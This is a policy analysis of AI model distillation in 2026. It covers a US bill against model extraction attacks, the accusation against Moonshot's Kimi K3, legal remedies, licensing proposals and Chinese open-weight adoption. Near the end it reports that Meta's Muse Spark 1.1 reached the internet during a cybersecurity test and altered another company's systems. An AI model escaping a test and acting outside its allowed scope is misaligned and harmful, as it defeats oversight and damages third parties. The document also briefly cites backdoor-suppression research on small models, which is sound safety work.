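The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, or from their timing relative to another model's development.

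Because of the third condition, a foreign company could commit an "attack" while using its real name and a paid account. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign company, not only Chinese ones, that carries out an extraction attack on an American-owned model, so a German start-up that trained a small model on a proprietary service's answers could qualify. The definition covers only foreign persons, so an American start-up that did the same would not qualify.

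*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports criticism that private terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary between companies and can change often. A provider could make permitted training count as an attack by editing the terms on its website. Critics would limit sanctions to cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

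If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to identify attackers and the networks that sell them accounts. The State Department would then publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts the American goods and technology a foreign company can obtain. In the bill's original text, this vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, so it would not apply to the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. The president could also freeze offenders' American assets, including for earlier attacks, but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped its attacks.

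The bill would not restrict distillation from a public open-weight model. It protects only models whose owners withhold the weights, and it excludes any training the owner has authorised.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16. The company said that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models it had tested. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), he said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

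On July 22 Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had covertly distilled Fable on a large scale to develop K3. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before publication.

Bessent's remark is hard to judge without knowing what officials measured. A text watermark is usually a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Finding Claude's pattern in K3 would suggest that K3 had learned from Claude's answers, but it would not show how Moonshot got them. Some could have come from the open web, like the answers from OpenAI's models that DeepSeek found in R1's training data.

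The timing also raised doubts. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that several people he spoke to didn't see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5, which had been out only briefly and had been unavailable for part of that time. This is a good reason to doubt that most of K3's training depended on Fable. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Moonshot used Fable's answers in post-training, which comes last and can be much shorter. If Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a developer can switch to distilling a new model within a day.

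China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that the Americans had ignored how little time separated the Chinese and American releases. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines did train Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model under a licence allowing broad reuse, whereas Anthropic had not given Moonshot permission to train on Claude's answers.

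Even some supporters of sanctions find the public evidence inadequate. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, writes that the evidence of who was responsible has come from the accusing companies' own investigations. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, or another independent body to learn to verify distillation attacks. That body would also need to distinguish these attacks from training on openly available data.

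### What American law could reach

None of the court decisions Sokhansanj discusses was about distilling a language model, so the legal position has to be inferred from cases on other subjects.

**Copyright** is poorly suited to preventing distillation. It can protect a model's software, but a distiller who sees only the model's answers doesn't copy the software, and the answers generally lack the human authorship that American copyright requires. Sokhansanj warns against extending copyright to the answers, because companies would then control what others do with text that no one at those companies wrote.

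**Patents** can cover a particular way of building or training a model. Collecting a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading companies haven't claimed that it does.

**Trade secret** law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's weights easily qualify, but anyone with an account can get its ordinary answers. Fedasiuk argues that the secret is the model's behaviour across millions of conversations, which a competitor can capture only by collecting answers systematically. He adds that access is hardly public, because customers must log in, pay and accept limits on use.

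The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a website. Each quote was public, but the defendant had allegedly taken enough of them to compete with the database's owner. Sokhansanj doubts the precedent would help an AI company, because the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Another recent lawsuit included a trade secret claim based on jailbreaking, but it settled before a court ruled on the merits.

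Sokhansanj accepts that the claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning or its token probabilities, but he sees no evidence that they have. Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning comes close, but a court would need to know how closely any reconstruction matched the original.

Contract law is the most direct way to enforce a ban on distillation. A model's owner can close the account of a user who breaks the terms and sue for losses. But the terms, like BLOOM's licence, bind only people who accepted them, and collecting money from a company in China would be difficult. Fedasiuk says there is no forum in which Moonshot would have to pay. Neither Anthropic's February announcement nor its July statement on open weights mentions a lawsuit.

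Sokhansanj thinks computer-access law offers the most promising case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but the Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) means that a person who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't violate it. Breaking a rule against training therefore isn't enough, though using a false identity to get back in after the provider has cut off access could violate the Act. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to obtain protected records.

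Fedasiuk thinks wire fraud laws could also apply to such schemes. But these laws would punish the deception rather than the training, and a conviction could not undo the release of a distilled model.

According to 何, the White House considers existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws inadequate against distillation on this scale, which helps explain the demand for a new law. Sokhansanj would rather help companies share information about fraudulent accounts, partly by assuring them that this would not break competition law. He also wants CAISI to study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities before Congress creates any new rights over a model's answers.

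### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

By mid-July the dispute over distillation had become linked to reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Jensen Huang promoted, came out on July 24 and also dealt with distillation. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral, and PPC Land later counted 77. They describe distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem and propose addressing it through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". They do not say whether breaking a provider's terms alone makes distillation unlawful.

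OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first but joined over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature was surprising because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

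Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or the Chinese military. He called instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

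Amodei's argument about distillation depends on the chip controls. China can make few advanced chips, which limits the models its companies can train from scratch. Distillation needs much less computing power, so a company with few chips can build a better model than it otherwise could. He thinks this could bring the best Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones, though he doesn't think it would let China overtake the United States. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, likewise describes distillation as a loophole in the chip controls.

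Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its call for targeted measures against unlawful extraction. He disagrees mainly about safety. The signatories argue that open weights help more people find faults and defend against attacks. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a defence could take years to prepare. He wants tests before release to settle the question.

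Nathan Lambert, who proposed the ATOM Project, had already accused Anthropic of seeking protection from competitors. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) calls the campaign against distillation *regulatory capture*, meaning that a company gets the government to make rules that serve the company. Lambert complains that Anthropic has published strong policy recommendations with "minimal technical evidence". He also argues that if Anthropic's models are as powerful as it claims, it should be able to secure its own API.

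Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and Lambert has an interest too because he wants funding for open models. Anthropic's interest doesn't make its allegations false, but independent evidence matters more when a penalty would damage the accuser's competitors. Amodei's rejection of a ban answers only part of Lambert's objection. Lambert worries that punishing the developers of open models could have much the same effect as banning the models, because companies build products on them expecting them to keep improving. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that freezing a Chinese laboratory's assets would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on its models.

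Nvidia's interests also conflict with Anthropic's. In *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, Albergotti (2026) notes that Nvidia wanted looser limits on chip exports, while the closed laboratories might want tighter ones.

Fedasiuk also gives reasons for enforcement that aren't about chips. He argues that American companies pay to advance the frontier while Chinese rivals obtain the results through fraud and give them away, which undercuts American companies around the world. He also fears that Chinese models could contain hidden faults or expose users' data to Chinese intelligence. But he credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese developers.

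He would therefore impose sanctions for fraud but not for distillation, and would treat training on the outputs of deliberately open models as fair competition. He also wants the government to support American open-weight models, partly by giving developers public computing time if they license the results permissively. Public models that anyone could distil from would fit this approach well.

### Stronger defences and new bills

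*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes new defences that Anthropic reported in October. The company said it had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract by 90–99% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also said its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate cases. If that figure applies to accounts, a service with a million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures reduced its revenue, took engineering time and might disrupt legitimate users.

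These results support Lambert's view that providers can do much to prevent distillation themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for immediate government action.

The defences may also have slowed at least one Chinese developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. An unnamed source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.AI had relied on American models to some extent, although Anthropic had not named it in February.

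Chinese developers also face a Commerce Department rule, in force since November 19, that limits their access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects that losing this computing power entirely could increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. With both restrictions in force, it will be hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the loss of a teacher model.

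In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass H.R. 8283, which had still not become law. Another House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing of open models.

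The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 could affect American developers who distil with permission. According to Zhou, section 1651 would stop the Department of Defense from buying or using models from a list of Chinese companies that includes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also bar models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation, even with a licence from the Chinese developer. Inkling could fall under the ban because of its Kimi training data, depending on how officials interpret "substantially". A publicly funded American model trained on Chinese models' answers would face the same risk, as would any model distilled from it. Its developers would therefore need to record and publish which models' answers they had used.

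## Proposals to open privately built models to distillation

The bills and defences of 2026 are meant to stop unauthorised distillation. They do not help an American start-up that wants to learn from Claude or GPT with permission. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* describes the indirect route such companies take instead. Chinese developers allegedly extract skills from American models and publish the resulting weights, and American companies then learn from those weights.

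Several proposals would allow distillation directly from privately built models. Unlike the plans for government-built models, they would leave private companies to pay for training, but change what those companies may forbid or must release.

### Cancelling the terms that forbid distillation

Ben Thompson made the simplest proposal in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he asks for a law with two parts. One would declare that collecting data to train models is fair use under American copyright law, which would protect the labs from copyright claims. The other would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, "for U.S. companies at a minimum".

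Thompson thinks this is fair because the labs built their own models from text that other people had put on the internet. The software developer Simon Willison made the same point, calling the proposal interesting because it addresses the hypocrisy of labs that train on unlicensed data and prohibit distillation of the result (Willison (2026)). But writers and publishers would lose their copyright claims in exchange for a right to distil that few of them have any use for.

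A customer could rely on the law as a defence if a lab sued. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 is a precedent. It voids standard contract terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews, and it lets the Federal Trade Commission enforce the ban. A lab could still obstruct a distiller by closing its account, capping the number of requests or hiding more of the model's reasoning, so Thompson's law would need to forbid that kind of retaliation too.

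Permitting distillation would matter most to companies that now obey the terms banning it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that labs have mostly not enforced the ban, with only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent Chinese ones. A graduate student who distils from GPT for a research project therefore risks little today, but a company with investors and lawyers risks more. Thompson argues that such companies' caution makes American open-weight models worse than Chinese ones.

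Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, would do even less to restrain distillation. 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026) reports remarks he made on September 10, days after the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had jointly warned of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. Asked what he would do about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, he said he would do nothing. He considers frontier models a kind of public good because they rest on public human knowledge. He thinks labs should protect their lead through pricing instead of regulation. He has an interest in cheap models, since 149 of the 196 start-ups at the event where he spoke work on AI or machine learning.

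Garry Tan's approach needs no new law but leaves the labs' terms in place, so a start-up that obeys them gains nothing. Pricing would also be a weak defence against distillation. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, 600,000 reasoning examples, each as long as R1's average answer to a competition problem, would cost about $158,000. A price high enough to deter a well-funded rival would drive away ordinary customers first. To charge distillers more than everyone else, a lab would have to sell training rights separately.

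### A paid licence to learn

In a proposal from Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, partners Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler call for frontier labs to sell "structured training rights" to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. Buyers could publish their student models or keep them private. Their access would trail the frontier and cover only specified abilities, and the lab would meter and audit it. Labs could leave out the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities.

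Labs would take part for the fee. If too few did, Meyer and Buhler suggest the government could make teacher access a condition of major federal AI contracts. They call the proposal a starting point and leave open who would qualify, how far access would lag behind the frontier, what it would cost and which abilities would stay restricted.

The condition might not work if labs could charge any price for a licence. A lab that didn't want to help its rivals could technically comply by offering a licence for $500 million, and sell none. The government would need a rule requiring reasonable prices, like the promises companies often make when their patents become part of a technical standard. The contract would also have to be worth more to a lab than the revenue it lost by licensing. A lab that lost $15 million a month, or $180 million a year, might prefer to give up a smaller federal contract.

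Google's private deal with Apple suggests that a voluntary market can exist. But Apple is a huge customer that uses its distilled models in its own products, and Google would be much less willing to sell to a start-up that wants to publish a competitor to Gemini. Still, the labs may find a paid licence easier to accept than Thompson's law, since OpenAI and Google both signed the July open letter, which favours commercial as well as legal remedies. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Y Combinator, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

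Auditing has a limit that Sequoia does not discuss. An auditor can check which answers a licensed company bought and how it used them. But once that company publishes its student model, anyone can distil from it, including the Chinese developers whom Meyer and Buhler want to keep out. The trailing access and the excluded abilities would reduce what leaks this way. Only a ban on publishing student models would stop it, and that would defeat much of the proposal's purpose.

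### Antitrust protection in return for weights

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same customers, those customers might sue, even if the labs had good reason to suspect them of fraud. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit. A *safe harbour* is a legal provision that protects companies from liability if they stay within set limits.

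In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that any lab claiming the safe harbour commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations. The labs could then cooperate on security, including against distillation of their newest models, and everyone else would get a steady supply of somewhat weaker American open-weight models.

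Gupta and his colleagues care about the schedule because American companies now publish weights irregularly and by choice. A software company that builds on an American open model can't tell whether or when a successor will arrive. The leading labs keep even their older models private, partly because they fear distillation. Under the trade, the labs would have to accept some distillation of models behind the frontier in exchange for help preventing distillation of their frontier models.

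A lab could publish a model on time but under a licence that forbids distilling it into rival models, as Meta's Llama 2 licence did. Congress could prevent this by making permission to distil a condition of the safe harbour.

The trade also depends on how much the labs want protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. If Congress gave labs this protection without requiring their weights in return, the labs would have little reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's terms.

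Politics could also prevent any deal. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A safe harbour limited to security, in exchange for published weights, would partly answer this criticism because competitors could use the weights. It would still let the largest labs discuss which customers to refuse, so regulators would have to watch how they used it.

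### A compulsory small model

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The lab would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then distil the large model into it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the large model, or 14 to 140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

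The lab would publish the weights under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, along with the training scripts or equivalent documentation and a general description of the data. Releases would be voluntary or subsidised in the first year and compulsory afterwards. Regulators could fine a lab that failed to comply, publicise the failure or suspend its future releases, and national AI safety institutes could audit its reports. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest enforcing the American version through the Export Control Reform Act. That law mainly lets the government stop technology from leaving the country, so it is an odd basis for forcing a company to publish its model weights, and Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

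The main purpose is safety research. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that outsiders could develop safety methods on the analog and transfer them to the large model. They cite an experiment by their co-author Oozeer on a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. A vector found in a model of 0.5 billion weights was translated for models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights, where it cut the rate at which a planted trigger set off bad behaviour from about 100% to under 5%. But those models were only three and six times as large as the small one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at the larger scale.

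The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This looks far too low for a model trained on the same data as a frontier system. The estimate allows 5,700 GPU hours for the initial training. Training Apertus 70B on 15 trillion tokens took around 6 million GPU hours, so training an 8B model on as much text would take roughly 690,000. At the paper's price of $12.29 per GPU hour, that comes to about $8.4 million. But this is still less than 1% of the budget for a lab that spends $1 billion on a model, so the argument that labs could afford it still holds.

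Upadhyay and colleagues' claim that the size limit would make analogs research tools rather than commercial substitutes for the original is harder to defend. They also cite evidence that distillation can shrink very large models with less than 2% loss of capability. DeepSeek's 32B student, which came close to R1 in mathematics, would have met the 5% limit. An analog good enough to be a useful teacher could also take a noticeable share of a lab's business in mathematics or routine programming.

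### The terms compared

| | Stratechery (Thompson) | Sequoia Capital | Manhattan Institute | Upadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a distiller can use | Outputs | Licensed teacher access, limited to specified abilities | Weights | Weights of a small version |
| Delay | None | Trails the frontier by a period still to be set | Releases on a predictable schedule | One to three months |
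| Price | The ordinary price of the service | A fee paid to the lab | Free to download | Free to download |
| Who qualifies | American companies at least | Verified Western and allied companies | Anyone | Anyone |
| Safety gate | None beyond the service's own safeguards | Labs can withhold sensitive biological and cyber abilities | Independent risk evaluation | Security evaluation by the lab |
| Legal authority needed | A new federal law | None for voluntary sales; contract conditions as a fallback | An antitrust safe harbour | A new mandate, or a stretched reading of export law |

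Thompson's proposed law would let distillers learn from the newest models, but only from their answers. The Manhattan Institute's trade would give distillers full token probabilities, which carry more information than answers alone, but from models that are no longer the newest. Sequoia's licence could in principle also include token probabilities, if a lab agreed to sell them.

### What a delay is worth to a lab

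Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model and earns $150 million a month from it. The table shows how much the lab earns before rivals may distil the model. The last column subtracts the cost of running the model, using Thompson's illustrative figure of 50 cents of computing per dollar of revenue.

| Delay before rivals may distil | Revenue by then | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
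| Six months | $900 million | $450 million |
| Twelve months | $1.8 billion | $900 million |

After running costs, the lab needs more than thirteen months to recover its $1 billion, so even the longest delay, twelve months, leaves it $100 million short. That delay looks generous if only revenue is counted, because the lab takes in $1 billion in just under seven months.

The table also leaves out everything the lab earns after distillation becomes legal. The lab would still have revenue then, because rivals need time to collect answers, train student models and win customers. Even if rivals immediately took a third of its sales, the lab would keep $50 million a month after running costs. It would recover its $1 billion after 20 months with no delay, 17 months with a six-month delay and 14 months with a twelve-month delay. If rivals took two thirds, those times would be 40, 28 and 16 months.

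Few models stay competitive that long. If the lab's own next model replaced this one after a year, and rivals had taken a third of its sales, the lab would be $400 million short with no delay, $250 million short with a six-month delay and $100 million short with a twelve-month delay. It would lose money even without distillation, which shows how much the result depends on the assumed revenue. The example also leaves out staff, failed experiments and competition from other labs' models, all of which make the lab's position worse. Licence fees under Sequoia's plan would improve it, and twenty buyers paying $10 million each would cover most of the shortfall in the six-month case.

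Publishing weights would probably cost the lab more than allowing distillation from outputs after the same delay, because cloud companies could sell the lab's own model the day the weights came out, without first training a student model.

A long delay protects the lab but makes the teacher model less useful. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in cyber abilities holds for other skills, an American model released after twelve months would often be a worse teacher than a Chinese model that anyone could already download. Start-ups would keep learning from Kimi and Qwen, and the policy would achieve little. A delay of up to about six months could make a real difference to start-ups, but it would also cost the lab the most revenue.

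### The labs' objections

The labs object on commercial grounds that they need high prices to pay for the next model. Thompson replies that they still think as if training were their main expense. He expects the market for running models to grow much faster than training costs, so labs could charge less and earn more through volume once they have enough computing power. He also expects customers to stay with tools they know, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

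Thompson's reply is based on the cost of producing an answer. Kimi K3 charges $15 per million output tokens, half of Sol's price, but reportedly uses significantly more tokens. If it needed twice as many, the output would cost the same. Thompson compares this to a commodity market in which three suppliers can each make ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $100, the next makes $50, and the most expensive makes nothing and eventually fails. He thinks the frontier labs resemble the cheapest supplier, because they have run models of a given quality for months before anyone else and so have had time to cut costs.

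This is a fair reason to expect the largest labs would survive, but it is a weaker one for a smaller frontier developer with the same training bill and higher running costs. The price in Thompson's market doesn't cover research, so only suppliers with a large cost advantage could pay for the next model.

Anthropic also objects to industrial-scale distillation on national security grounds. Thompson answers that distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of ordinary requests to a service. In October, however, Anthropic reported a large cut in extractable reasoning, which suggests that he overstates the difficulty. Sequoia and the Manhattan Institute accept more of Anthropic's objection and would keep or strengthen defences against unauthorised distillation while opening a legal route for others.

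The labs' safety objection applies most strongly to published weights and is why Amodei wants tests before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes opening models in tiers, and only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. Tech Policy Press argues that open-weight releases need the same testing as closed ones. It cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version.

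The Manhattan Institute's independent evaluation does the most to address this objection, but it could discourage labs from making their open models safe. Masnick notes that Anthropic has so far refused to release any open-weight model. A lab that preferred to keep its weights private could claim the antitrust protection, do little to make its open version safe, and withhold the weights when that version failed the evaluation. To prevent this, the government could suspend a lab's protection until one of its models passed.

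## Chinese open-weight models and the effect on competition

The proposals to open private models assume that companies will compete harder once they can distil a strong model. Chinese developers' releases already provide a rough test of that assumption. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Z.AI's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi are capable and free to download, and many of their licences allow distillation.

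The spread of Chinese open-weight models is the best available evidence of how a publicly funded model might affect a market, but it is indirect. Chinese companies publish for commercial reasons and release new models often, while a public programme might release one every year or two. The companies also get some public support. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, mentions state-guided investment funds, public computing and vouchers for computing time, but warns that the effect of this support is hard to separate from that of good engineering.

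### How far the models have spread

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, where developers can label a fine-tuned model with the model they started from. They counted labelled models with more than five downloads and left out copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own computers. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

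This count shows which models developers build on, so it misses when they train on another model's outputs. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers would count only as a Llama model. Downloads give a better idea of the demand for distilled models. By May 23, 2026, people had downloaded DeepSeek-R1 24.8 million times and the 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from it 24.7 million times.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company might download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Lambert wants funding for American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps his case.

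Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, support the same conclusion. Taboga estimated how many tokens OpenRouter handled per week and how many went to proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four labs' proprietary models, trillion tokens | The four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
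| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share hardly changed in the year after R1 came out, then collapsed in six months as more Chinese models arrived. One excellent release was evidently not enough to change the market. The four labs' traffic nonetheless grew almost fortyfold because total use grew even faster.

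In the week ending November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion of these tokens, while the three American models accounted for 19 trillion. American companies are a large part of this demand. Foundation Capital reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models handled more than 60% of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter, up from under 10% at the start of 2025.

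OpenRouter's users aren't typical, because they chose a service that makes switching models easy. Its data leave out consumer applications, companies' own servers and requests sent directly to a developer's API. Promotional giveaways can also inflate the totals, as Dataconomy notes about MiniMax M2.5.

A public model would not necessarily attract as many users as Qwen. Lambert and Brand put downloads of models from the publicly supported Ai2 at 14.8 million by late March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen. They suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. Qwen also comes in many small sizes that are cheap to run. A government that wants its models to be widely used would do well to publish a range of small students along with its large teacher.

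### Why open models are cheap to use

Rival hosts push the price of an open model towards its computing cost, but the owner of a proprietary model faces no such competition for that model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied this difference on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price and speed, while five offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

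Weighted by use, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and proprietary models cost $1.86. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in price (on a logarithmic scale). Model size may explain part of that 5%, if small models are both cheaper to run and easier for many hosts to offer.

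Because of the price gap, the labs' share of tokens understates their share of spending. If 2025's average prices still applied in July 2026 and all other models sold at the open-model price, the four labs' 23% of tokens would have accounted for about 70% of spending. Yicai Global likewise reports that Chinese developers have had trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a low price. R1 launched at $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60, but Kimi K3 launched at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Taboga reports that running every test in the index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $712 with the somewhat weaker GLM-5.2. K3 is expensive to run, and Moonshot's restrictions on large hosts also limit competition. A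 public model with no restrictions on hosts would let competition push the price down to the cost of computing, but not below it.

### How much could buyers save?

In summer 2025, OpenRouter users sent about 80% of their tokens to proprietary models, even though open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. To estimate what users were losing, Nagle and Yue identified, for each week, the proprietary models that an open model beat on both price and a benchmark. They calculated that if everyone using the worse model had switched to the open one, average prices would have fallen by about 70% and average benchmark scores would have risen by about 14%.

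The estimated saving of $24.8 billion a year comes from applying the median saving of 70.6% to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for 2025. This assumes that OpenRouter, with just under 1% of the market, is representative of the rest. It also leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledges in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* A company that has built its software around one model must test and adjust everything again before switching to another. Other companies want a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong.

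The benefit that open models had already delivered was much smaller. If they had disappeared and their users had moved to the cheapest adequate proprietary models, spending would have risen by between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, at most 5% of the estimated potential savings. One reason is that the large labs also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, which Nagle and Yue presume Google distilled from a larger one. Proprietary models have since lost share on OpenRouter, which suggests that buyers have claimed more of the savings.

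### The gap in December 2026

Amazon's Ergo gives a more recent comparison. On Amazon's cloud, it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026). Amazon reports the percentage scores below. The first test uses tasks from Amazon's businesses that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Model | Weights | Amazon's private coding tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
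|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |

On DeepSWE, a public benchmark, two of the open models beat both proprietary ones, but on Amazon's private tasks they were at least 15 points behind. Amazon's choice of tasks may favor Ergo, but it can't explain why Kimi and GLM did so much worse than the proprietary models. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to public benchmarks or to similar problems. If that was also true in 2025, Nagle and Yue counted some models as better and cheaper that were only cheaper, and they overestimated the savings.

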